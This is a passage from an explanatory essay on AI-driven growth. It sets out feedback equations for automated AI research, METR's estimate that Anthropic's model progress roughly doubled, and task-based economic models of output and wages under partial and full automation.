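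Yudkowsky also doubts that output would give a warning, because regulation and slow adoption could keep AI out of much of the economy until very late. If so, AI could fail Christiano's test even if its capability rose smoothly.

Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on predictions that would separate their views. They did find one, which was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky, but only by odds of about two to one, and rapid progress in mathematics is weak evidence about self-improvement.

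### The feedback equation

Economists can put the disagreement into an equation. Let A be the level of AI software, for example how much useful work it does on a given computer, and let R be research effort. A standard model of how ideas accumulate is:

(dA/dt)/A = θR^λA^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of software, and θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort helps. It is usually below one, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.8, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate from the same effort by about 43 percent.

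Now suppose that AI does a share f of the research, while the number of researchers and computers stays fixed. In the simplest version, R = A^f. Doubling A then raises research effort by 41 percent if f is 0.5 and by 100 percent if f is 1. Substituting this into the first equation gives:

(dA/dt)/A = θA^(λf − β)

Growth accelerates only if f is greater than β/λ. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, the threshold is f = 0.8. The table shows what happens above and below that threshold, assuming f then stays constant.

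| Automated share of research (f) | Change in growth rate with each doubling of A | Time taken by the eleventh doubling, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Falls 7% | 2 years |
| 0.8 | None | 1 year |
| 0.9 | Rises 7% | 6 months |
| 1.0 | Rises 15% | 3 months |

When f is 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into less than eight years. Economists call the point where the quantity becomes infinite a singularity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop holding before then, but it can describe a very large acceleration first.

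A gradual rise in automation can therefore turn slowing growth into accelerating growth without any jump in capability. A forecaster who had watched growth slow while f rose from 0.6 to 0.7 would have little reason to expect it to accelerate at 0.9. The equation supports this part of Yudkowsky's argument.

But growth changes little as f crosses the threshold. If f stopped at 0.81, A would have to double 100 times, growing by a factor of about 10^30, before the growth rate doubled. A reactor just above its threshold surges in power within minutes because a generation of neutrons lasts around a tenth of a second, whereas a round of AI research takes weeks or months. A sudden break would require f to rise quickly to well above the threshold.

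The threshold's position is also uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of the returns to software research, which correspond to λ/β here. Two estimates for computer vision, 1.2 and 1.26, put the threshold close to 0.8. An estimate of 1.89 for language models puts it at about 0.53. With an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, even full automation would not reach the threshold.

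### Computers and people as bottlenecks

In the formula R = A^f, the elasticity of substitution between AI and human researchers is one, so better AI can always make up for a shortage of people. If research instead needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, the tasks left to people limit its speed. If AI does half the tasks instantly and people move to the other half, research speed at most doubles. The limit is tenfold if AI does 90 percent of the tasks and a hundredfold if it does 99 percent. Better software cannot raise these limits unless it takes over more tasks.

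Computing power is another possible bottleneck, because researchers have to test their ideas by running experiments. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* points out that computing power for AI experiments and AI software have both improved unusually fast, each by around three- to fourfold a year. This would make sense if software progress needed computing power as well as ideas. In that case, an AI that had ideas a hundred times as fast would soon lack the computing power to test them.

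One estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. According to Epoch AI, an elasticity that low would end a software-only singularity before efficiency had improved tenfold. But nobody has a good estimate for AI research. Tadepalli reports that existing estimates range from no substitution between computing and researchers to easy substitution.

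### Feedback through the rest of the economy

Better software can also speed up research in other fields, which may help software in return. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy as a network of research sectors that raise each other's productivity, with two feedback loops. The technological loop runs between sectors. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips, which then speed up software research. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive in the model when the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

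Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate progress alone can do so together. Suppose a 10 percent improvement in software leads, through software research, to a further improvement of 9 percent. Each round is smaller than the last, so progress slows. If the first improvement also brings another 2 percent through better chips and larger research budgets, the next round is 11 percent and progress accelerates.

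Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. According to Tadepalli, one trend they report is that the headcount of AI laboratories has grown by roughly 140 percent a year since ChatGPT came out. In the simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

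The six-year figure depends on the assumption that AI fully automates software research, so it is not a forecast of when that will happen. The 5 percent figure is more surprising because, if it is right, growth could become explosive while people still did nearly all the work outside software research.

### Is automation fast enough?

Tadepalli asks whether software research could sustain an explosion if the numbers of people and computers stayed fixed. The usual model adds all research effort together, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work it does per unit of computing power.

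An explosion requires both AI's efficiency and the share of tasks it can do to rise fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to people still limit progress. If only the share of tasks rises, a company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. For example, a company that can run 1,000 AI researchers can assign them more flexibly when they learn new skills, but it still has only 1,000 of them.

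Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and the lengths of 96 METR tasks to estimate how fast the share of automated tasks is rising. If research tasks have a similar spread of lengths, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. Three doublings would leave about 6 percent of the original amount. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, but Tadepalli counts only 46 percent of that growth because the rest came from using more computing power.

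An explosion requires two ratios to exceed one, one for efficiency and one for automation. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research staff. On a logarithmic scale, these have grown by about 0.92 and 0.86 a year, which gives a ratio of 1.07. The equivalent ratio for automation is 3.45, well above one. The efficiency ratio is only just high enough, because each doubling of research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and AI must become twice as efficient to sustain the next doubling.

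Because the inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for them. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the runs, and in another 37 percent only the efficiency condition failed. An explosion occurred in 85 percent of the runs in the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress, but in none of those in the slowest fifth. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are noisy and come from past AI development. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, the bottleneck that Epoch AI worries about most.

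In this model, an explosion can happen even though the human share of research shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Anyone waiting for AI to fully automate research could therefore miss the acceleration.

These results agree with those of Davidson and colleagues more than they appear to from the headline numbers. In the median simulation, the lower of Tadepalli's two ratios is 0.99, so software research falls just short of sustaining an explosion on its own. A little feedback from other sectors could make up the difference, though building chip factories takes far longer than rewriting software.

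### Research first, or everything else first?

Epoch AI expects automation to transform ordinary work before it transforms research. It estimates that research and development accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour, so AI companies have more to gain from automating ordinary jobs.

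Research jobs also include much more than reasoning. Epoch AI reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do, such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples, and judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone. An AI that could do the whole job could probably already do many other jobs. On this view, waves of automation would disrupt the labour market well before any explosion in research, which is close to what Christiano expects.

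However, the medical scientist is a poor model for an AI researcher, because most AI research happens on computers. Epoch AI also argued that better programming tools had brought only marginal gains in the pace of research, but it wrote when GPT-4.5 was a current model. Its argument about economic value may be right even if its argument about timing is wrong, because AI could speed up its own development first and produce most of its economic value elsewhere later.

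### What happened at Anthropic

Until recently, most evidence on how much AI helps with AI research was indirect. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks mostly test software engineering and cover little of the work of choosing which ideas to pursue.

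METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives more direct evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

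The main measurement, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

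Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's private central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

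Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include models that Anthropic uses internally but has not released. In the public record, leading models stayed close to the trend for reasoning models through the autumn of 2026, so a forecaster with only public data could notice a change of pace months late. The measurement also uses an index, so "twice as fast" depends on the spacing of its scale, as it did for the speed-up of 2024.

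That earlier speed-up is also a reason for caution, because the pace of progress roughly doubled then too, after a change in training methods and while people still did most of the research. METR's comparison of two periods shows that the pace rose, but an intelligence explosion requires it to keep rising. In the feedback equation, a rapid increase in f can raise growth for a while even if f stays below the threshold. Growth then slows again as ideas get harder to find.

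### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result and concludes that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain for individual researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

AI progress comes from both better software and more computing power. If each had contributed half of earlier progress and computing power kept growing at the same rate, software would have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

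Software research needs both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the pace of research rises with the square root of labour. Making research two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour. Cotra roughly estimates that it would take about ten times as much, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Ten times as much labour here means researchers who think, read and type ten times as fast, since hiring ten times as many people would achieve less.

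Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which agrees surprisingly well. But staff are not very reliable judges of this. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

If Cotra's estimate is about right, most of the tenfold gain does not turn into faster progress, which is what partial bottlenecks would produce. Davidson (2026) observes in *Updates from METR report* that the estimate also counts against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument. If experiments rigidly limited research, faster labour should have made little difference while computing grew at its old pace.

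Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper on innovation networks, now thinks that AI will fully automate AI research much sooner than he had expected. But he has become only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow, because a shortage of computing power could still limit progress later. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

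Anthropic defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. The company told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. The factor of two is a convention, since nothing in the feedback equation changes at that speed.

Following the same company for longer would give better evidence. If progress kept accelerating while computing and staff grew at their old rates, the case for an explosion would be much stronger. If progress settled at twice the old pace, AI's help would look more like another one-off improvement in method. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies also track how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital rather than staff, which would help to estimate f. Benchmarks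 alone may become less useful for this, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

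## How do economists model AI that takes over work task by task?

The feedback equation for AI research includes f, the share of research that AI does, and economists model automation in the whole economy in a similar way. In a task model, a country's output comes from many tasks, each done by people or machines, and better AI raises the share that machines do. That share can rise from 20 percent to 60 and then to 95, and nothing in the equations marks the arrival of AGI.

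In these models, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine costs no more than a person. Suppose a clerk costs $4 for each invoice checked, and software costs $6 this year, $4 next year and $2 the year after. Switching next year saves nothing at first because the costs are equal. The saving comes a year later and grows as the software improves. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) prove more generally that if costs change smoothly, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes from then relying on machines, which improve faster than people do.

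### Why automation has not sped up growth

The economist Joseph Zeira published an early version of the model in 1998. In its simplest form, output is:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

K is capital, such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the general level of technology. The exponent α is the share of tasks that machines do. If A grows at rate g, output per worker eventually grows at g/(1−α), because machines help produce more machines. If g is 1 percent, that growth rate is 1.5 percent when machines do a third of the tasks and 2 percent when they do half.

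Growth and capital's share of income should therefore have risen as automation spread. In the United States, both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, as electrification, antibiotics, computers and the internet arrived. Perhaps those inventions kept growth from falling.

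Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested that people may invent new tasks as quickly as machines take over old ones. For example, a bank that no longer needs tellers to count cash might hire people to investigate online fraud. In that case, the automated share of tasks and the growth rate both stay the same.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks below one, instead of at one as in Zeira's formula, so the tasks that people still do can become bottlenecks. This builds on William Baumol's 1967 observation, now called Baumol's cost disease. Sectors where productivity grows quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy because their products become cheap. Slower sectors take up more of people's spending, and growth comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

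Automation raises capital's share of income by giving machines more tasks, but lowers it by reducing the price of what they produce. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over the same fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent, yet growth settles at a steady rate and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them have become very expensive compared with everything else.

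Something similar can happen within a job. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) recalls the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton saying in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their work, so software that speeds it up can make the rest more valuable.

Aghion and colleagues suggest that AI may be the next phase of 150 years of automation "rather than a discrete break". One advantage they see in this view is that it lets economists use historical data to study AI. That is a good reason to start with the assumption, but not evidence that it is true.

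### What happens when machines do half the work

The version with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, is:

Y = (∫ yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, and the integral adds up all the tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. When σ is one half, the exponent (σ−1)/σ equals −1, and the formula becomes much simpler:

Y = 1 / ∫ (1/yᵢ) di

Total output is the harmonic mean of the task outputs, which is 1 divided by the average of their reciprocals. If every task starts with an output of 1, total output is also 1.

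Now suppose machines become infinitely productive at a share s of the tasks, while all workers stay in their current tasks. The automated tasks add nothing to the average, because 1 divided by a huge number is almost zero. The other tasks still contribute 1 each, so the average is 1−s and output is 1/(1−s). If machines are infinitely productive at half of the tasks, output only doubles.

The workers who used to do the automated tasks contribute nothing in this calculation. If they spread evenly over the remaining tasks, each task gets 1/(1−s) times as much labour and produces 1/(1−s) times as much. The average falls to (1−s)², and output rises to 1/(1−s)². The table shows how many times larger output becomes and includes results for an elasticity of 0.3 for comparison.

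| Share of tasks automated | Workers stay, σ = 0.5 | Workers move, σ = 0.5 | Workers stay, σ = 0.3 | Workers move, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

For any elasticity σ below one, the gain is 1/(1−s) raised to the power σ/(1−σ) if workers stay and to the power 1/(1−σ) if they move. If the elasticity is one or more, unlimited productivity at even a single task makes total output infinite. Jones and Tonetti consider this a reason to think the true elasticity is below one.

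Both assumptions about workers are extreme. An unemployed translator will eventually find other work, but can't rewire a house as well as an electrician. The real gain from a given amount of automation probably lies between the two columns, which at 90 percent automation with σ at 0.5 means somewhere from 10 to 100.

The elasticity matters about as much, and economists disagree about it. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They cite studies that mostly put the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole at 0.3 to 0.7, and argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower. They also point to computers, whose share of US business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent even though computing power grew enormously, as one would expect if the elasticity were below one. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and report that estimates range from below one to above it.

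### From shares of tasks to shares of GDP

The table assumes that all tasks start out equally important. In a real economy, some tasks cost far more than others, so s has to be a share of spending. Jones and Tonetti put software at about 2 percent of US GDP. If software tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by about 2 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, and by about 0.9 percent with an elasticity of 0.3.

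They then do the same for all cognitive work, which they assume accounts for a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, GDP rises by just under a fifth. That is surprisingly small for something many people would call AGI, but the calculation again leaves displaced workers idle. If they all moved into physical work, were as good at it as the people already there, and so doubled the labour available for it, the same production function would give a gain of about 48 percent. If the elasticity were also 0.5 instead of 0.3, GDP would double.

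These calculations compare two levels of GDP and don't include the time it takes to get from one to the other. A 48 percent gain adds about one percentage point a year to growth if it takes forty years, and about eight points a year if it takes five.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, avoids most of this modeling by using a version of Hulten's theorem. It implies that the economy-wide gain from many small improvements is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on them. If AI cuts costs by 10 percent on tasks that make up 5 percent of the economy, the gain is about 0.5 percent.

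Acemoglu concludes that AI will raise total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, the estimate starts from a study that found about 20 percent of tasks exposed to AI. It then counts only the 23 percent of those tasks that firms could profitably automate within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of the economy. A productivity gain of 0.66 percent therefore implies an average cost saving of about 14 percent on the affected tasks. With that gain, an economy that would otherwise have grown by 2 percent a year would grow by about 2.07 percent.

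If firms could profitably use AI on all the exposed tasks, with the same average saving, the formula would give a gain of about 2.9 percent. If better AI also raised exposure to 60 percent of tasks and the saving to 40 percent, the gain would be about 24 percent. The formula is no longer accurate for gains that large. For example, if half of all tasks became free, it would give a gain of 50 percent, whereas the production function with an elasticity of 0.5 gives at least 100 percent.

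Economists who accept Acemoglu's general approach have reached much higher estimates by choosing other inputs. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, about ten times his figure. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework to a different measure of exposure, which counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. Korinek and colleagues place both forecasts near a scenario in which AI raises GDP by about 8 percent by 2030.

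The main weakness of Acemoglu's estimate is that it fixes the list of exposed tasks in advance. The list is based on a 2023 study, and leading models can now complete tasks many times longer than they could then. A ten-year forecast has to allow for tasks that AI will learn to do during those years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues more broadly that Acemoglu tries to assess AI's effect on the whole economy but sets aside the most important ways AI could affect it. His 0.66 percent figure is better read as an estimate of how much early-2020s AI could raise productivity once firms adopted it.

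### Projecting past automation forward

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the automated share of tasks keeps rising. No records show which tasks machines did in each decade since 1950, so they estimated the past rise by asking a version of ChatGPT that does online research to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far each had been automated in each period. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

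Combining these figures with official data on output, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Even so, most growth in their model has come from giving machines new tasks. If no further tasks had been automated after 1950, machines would have kept getting better at the tasks they already did, but at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have been lost.

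Jones and Tonetti call their reliance on ChatGPT a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimate falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The argument that people are the slow link may still be right, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

The projections add a feedback loop in which higher output pays for more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. Jones and Tonetti start their simulations in 2020 and run the model once with machines improving at the rate they have in private business as a whole, and once with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

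| | AI continues past patterns | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people at the start | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Income per person in 2040 | 3% above the old trend | About 2.4 times the old trend |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite, unless people must always do some essential tasks |

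If past patterns continue, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. In the faster case it passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti regard the two cases as extremes and expect something in between.

The figures are provisional. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft put the slower case 4 percent above trend in 2040 and 19 percent above it in 2060. The March version lowered these figures to 3 and 13 percent, and slides that Jones presented in May give 4 and 15 percent. The slides also raise growth in the faster case to 13 percent by 2040. These revisions are small compared with the difference between the two cases. Both cases use the same elasticity of 0.3, so that difference comes from how fast machines improve and take over tasks.

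### Will the old rate of automation hold?

At 1.7 percent a year, machines would take about 41 years to automate half of the tasks people still do. At 15 percent a year, it would take four to five years. The projections therefore depend heavily on whether AI will automate work at a pace similar to that of tractors and spreadsheets.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that hard-to-automate tasks won't keep growth slow, and expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they contain almost nothing about recent AI. Earlier machines had to be designed for one task at a time, but AI systems can now apply what they learn on one task to another, so the tasks that remain after a century of automation may not stay hard to automate for long.

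That is a sound reason to doubt the slower case. The 30 percent forecast is much weaker, because it also assumes that robots will match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030. The main evidence is rapid progress on cognitive tests, which Bayesian Investor expects to carry over to physical tasks. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as caring for a confused dementia patient at night or rewiring an old building. Jones also notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after the driverless races of 2005.

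In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) questions how the model treats invention. The model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern. In practice, a task that holds back the whole economy becomes expensive, which gives companies a strong reason to invent something specifically for that task. If electricians became the main limit on construction, for example, investors would put more money into robots that can wire houses.

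Coey also points out that the model assigns each task to either a person or a machine. When someone uses an AI assistant to find a fault and then repairs it by hand, the work fits neither category. If AI makes people faster at the tasks they keep, those tasks hold back growth less than the model predicts. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

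Korinek and colleagues assume different rates of automation instead of projecting one from the past. They also divide each task into instances, such as individual contracts to review, so AI can take over a task gradually. By 2030, GDP is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI in their modest scenario, 8.3 percent higher in the substantial one and 32 percent higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. The scenarios exclude advances in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation.

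Charles Jones co-wrote that paper and the one with Tonetti, and both assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks below one, which creates bottlenecks. Bottlenecks alone therefore do not imply slow growth over the next few years. The low projections also assume slow automation.

Nobody directly measures how fast AI is taking over tasks across the economy, so Acemoglu relied on a study of tasks' exposure to AI, and Jones and Tonetti asked a chatbot. Korinek and colleagues chose their three scenarios to span published forecasts. They also asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do eight cognitive tasks and how widely people would use it. With the median answers as inputs, the model shows GDP rising by about 8 percent by 2030 and cognitive employment falling by 4 percent. Capability indexes can't yet replace these sources, because a higher score doesn't show how many more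 tasks firms would find cheaper to automate.

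## What changes in the models when AI can do all work?

In a task model, the last few tasks can matter more than all the earlier ones. While 1 percent of tasks still require people, those tasks limit output, and the people who do them can earn very high wages. Once machines can do those tasks too, employers have no reason to pay a person more than a machine costs. The model can therefore give very different results at 100 percent automation than at any lower share.

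Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, derive the highest possible wage at each level of automation with unlimited machines. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, this maximum is 1/(1−s)², where s is the share of tasks that machines can do. The table gives this maximum in multiples of the wage after full automation.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Highest possible wage |
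|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 99% | 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 |

From the first four rows alone, a reader would expect the wage ceiling to keep rising. Actual wages stay below that ceiling because no economy has unlimited machines. For the same reason, wages can start to fall well before machines do every task.

### When workers stop being scarce

Korinek and Suh start from tasks much smaller than those in a job description. Giving a lecture, for example, involves recalling a theory, producing speech and reading students' faces. They rank these tasks by complexity, measured by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of figures needs very little, while walking over rough ground needs a lot, although people find it easy. As computing power grows, a frontier moves up the ranking, and machines can do everything below it.

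New jobs do not protect workers from automation in this model, because they only recombine the same small tasks. Writing prompts for chatbots was a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, typing, reading and judging the result, all of which people did before.

Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, 20 workers, and 80 machines that each work as fast as a person. If machines can do 70 of the tasks, each of those gets 1.14 machines, while each of the other 30 gets two-thirds of a worker. Workers are scarce, and with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, they earn about three times as much as a machine.

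If machines can do 90 tasks, each of those tasks gets 0.89 machines, while the 20 workers are spread over the other ten, two to a task. Half of the workers are then better used on tasks that machines can also do, where they compete directly with machines. A worker's wage falls to what a machine earns, even though ten tasks still need a person. This happens once the automated share of tasks reaches 80 percent, which is the machines' share of the combined workforce. If the economy later built 400 machines, workers would be scarce again and their wages would recover.

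Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this as a race between automation, which tends to pull wages down, and the accumulation of capital, which raises them. Korinek and Suh work out who wins if human tasks have no upper limit of complexity, so that machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks every year. In their simulations, capital can grow by 18 percent a year in the long run. Their formulas then give:

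| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 14% | 8% |
| Over 18% | None, after a fall to the machine's level |

Faster automation helps workers up to a rate of 9 percent a year, beyond which it hurts them. Jones and Tonetti estimated a past rate of 1.7 percent, far below that threshold. Automating half of the remaining tasks in four years would be a rate of about 17 percent, close to the point where wages stop growing. These thresholds depend on how fast the stock of machines can grow, and 18 percent a year is far faster than capital has grown in any rich country.

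If human tasks have an upper limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save. Korinek and Suh think a limit is plausible because the brain's computing capacity is finite. They simulate full automation after five years and after twenty, the ends of a range Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. Output growth settles at 18 percent a year in both cases. Wages collapse before full automation, after about three years in the faster case. Their starting values imply that a worker's pay falls by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5.

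The jump at 100 percent is therefore in the ceiling. Wages themselves would have fallen earlier, while people still had tasks of their own, so an economist who waited for AGI before looking for an effect on pay would miss the fall.

The size of the fall in wages is much less certain than the mechanism. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that a different calibration would fit the same historical data equally well but give a different wage after full automation. Korinek and Suh also hold the general level of technology fixed in these simulations. When they let machines automate research as well, technology improves fast enough to raise wages again.

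### Wages tied to the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing. An economy still needs enough computing power to use that knowledge, so knowing how to replace an accountant has little effect if doing so takes a whole data centre.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Growth can continue without more supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, though people would miss it if it disappeared. As computing power grows without limit, the economy automates all bottleneck work and may leave some supplementary work to people.

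If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is simply:

Y = A × (Q + H)

When AI can do all work, output is A(Q + H), where Q is the amount of computing power, H is the amount it would take to replace every worker, and A is the output from one unit of computing. People and machines each add to output separately, whereas in earlier task models they make each other more productive. If Q is 900 and H is 100, workers receive 10 percent of income. If computing power then grows tenfold, output rises about ninefold, wages don't change, and the labour share falls to 1.1 percent.

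A person's wage depends on how much computing their work saves. If the computing needed to replace an accountant could earn $30,000 a year elsewhere, no firm will pay the accountant more than that. The same cap applies to supplementary work, because a hotel would automate its reception desk if receptionists cost more than the computing needed to replace them.

The labour share could take a long time to fall after someone works out how to build AI that can do all work. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, if software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That stock has doubled about every ten months. At that pace, the number of virtual researchers would match the world's eight billion people in about eight years. The calculation assumes that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Restrepo cites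 estimates as high as 10^18, which would add about eight more years.

Wages can fall gradually or suddenly, depending on whether affordable computing or the necessary software arrives last. Suppose interpreters earn $60,000 a year. If the software exists but the computing to replace an interpreter costs $100,000, wages start to fall only when that cost drops to $60,000, and then decline along with it. If computing is already cheap and only the software is missing, its release could cut an interpreter's wage from $60,000 to $20,000 at once. Restrepo's model therefore allows either a smooth or a jagged transition to the same final economy.

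### Do workers end up poorer?

Restrepo finds that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. If they earned less outside the zone than they could inside it, moving them there would raise total output, so a competitive economy would already have moved them.

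Restrepo's model starts with no machines, whereas Korinek and Suh's starts with machines that already do 61 percent of the tasks and make the remaining human work more valuable. Workers in Korinek and Suh's model lose the advantage those earlier machines had given them, but they too end up no worse off than in an economy where machines do nothing.

In Trammell and Korinek's account, capital can go into equipment that people use, such as excavators, or into robots that work alone. If robots become a better investment, money moves out of excavators, and each construction worker has less equipment and produces less. Moving to a zone without AGI would protect these workers only if they could take the excavators with them.

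Other assumptions give rising wages. In an economy with only capital and labour, robots that are imperfect substitutes for workers resemble immigrants with different skills. Some workers lose, but total pay for the existing workforce rises because the robots are better at some tasks than at others. If the robots are perfect substitutes, wages either stagnate once capital is abundant enough or grow slowly. Trammell and Korinek conclude in their 2026 review in the *Annual Review of Economics* that wages may rise or fall. They are much more confident that growth would accelerate and the labour share would fall sharply.

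### Most work or all work

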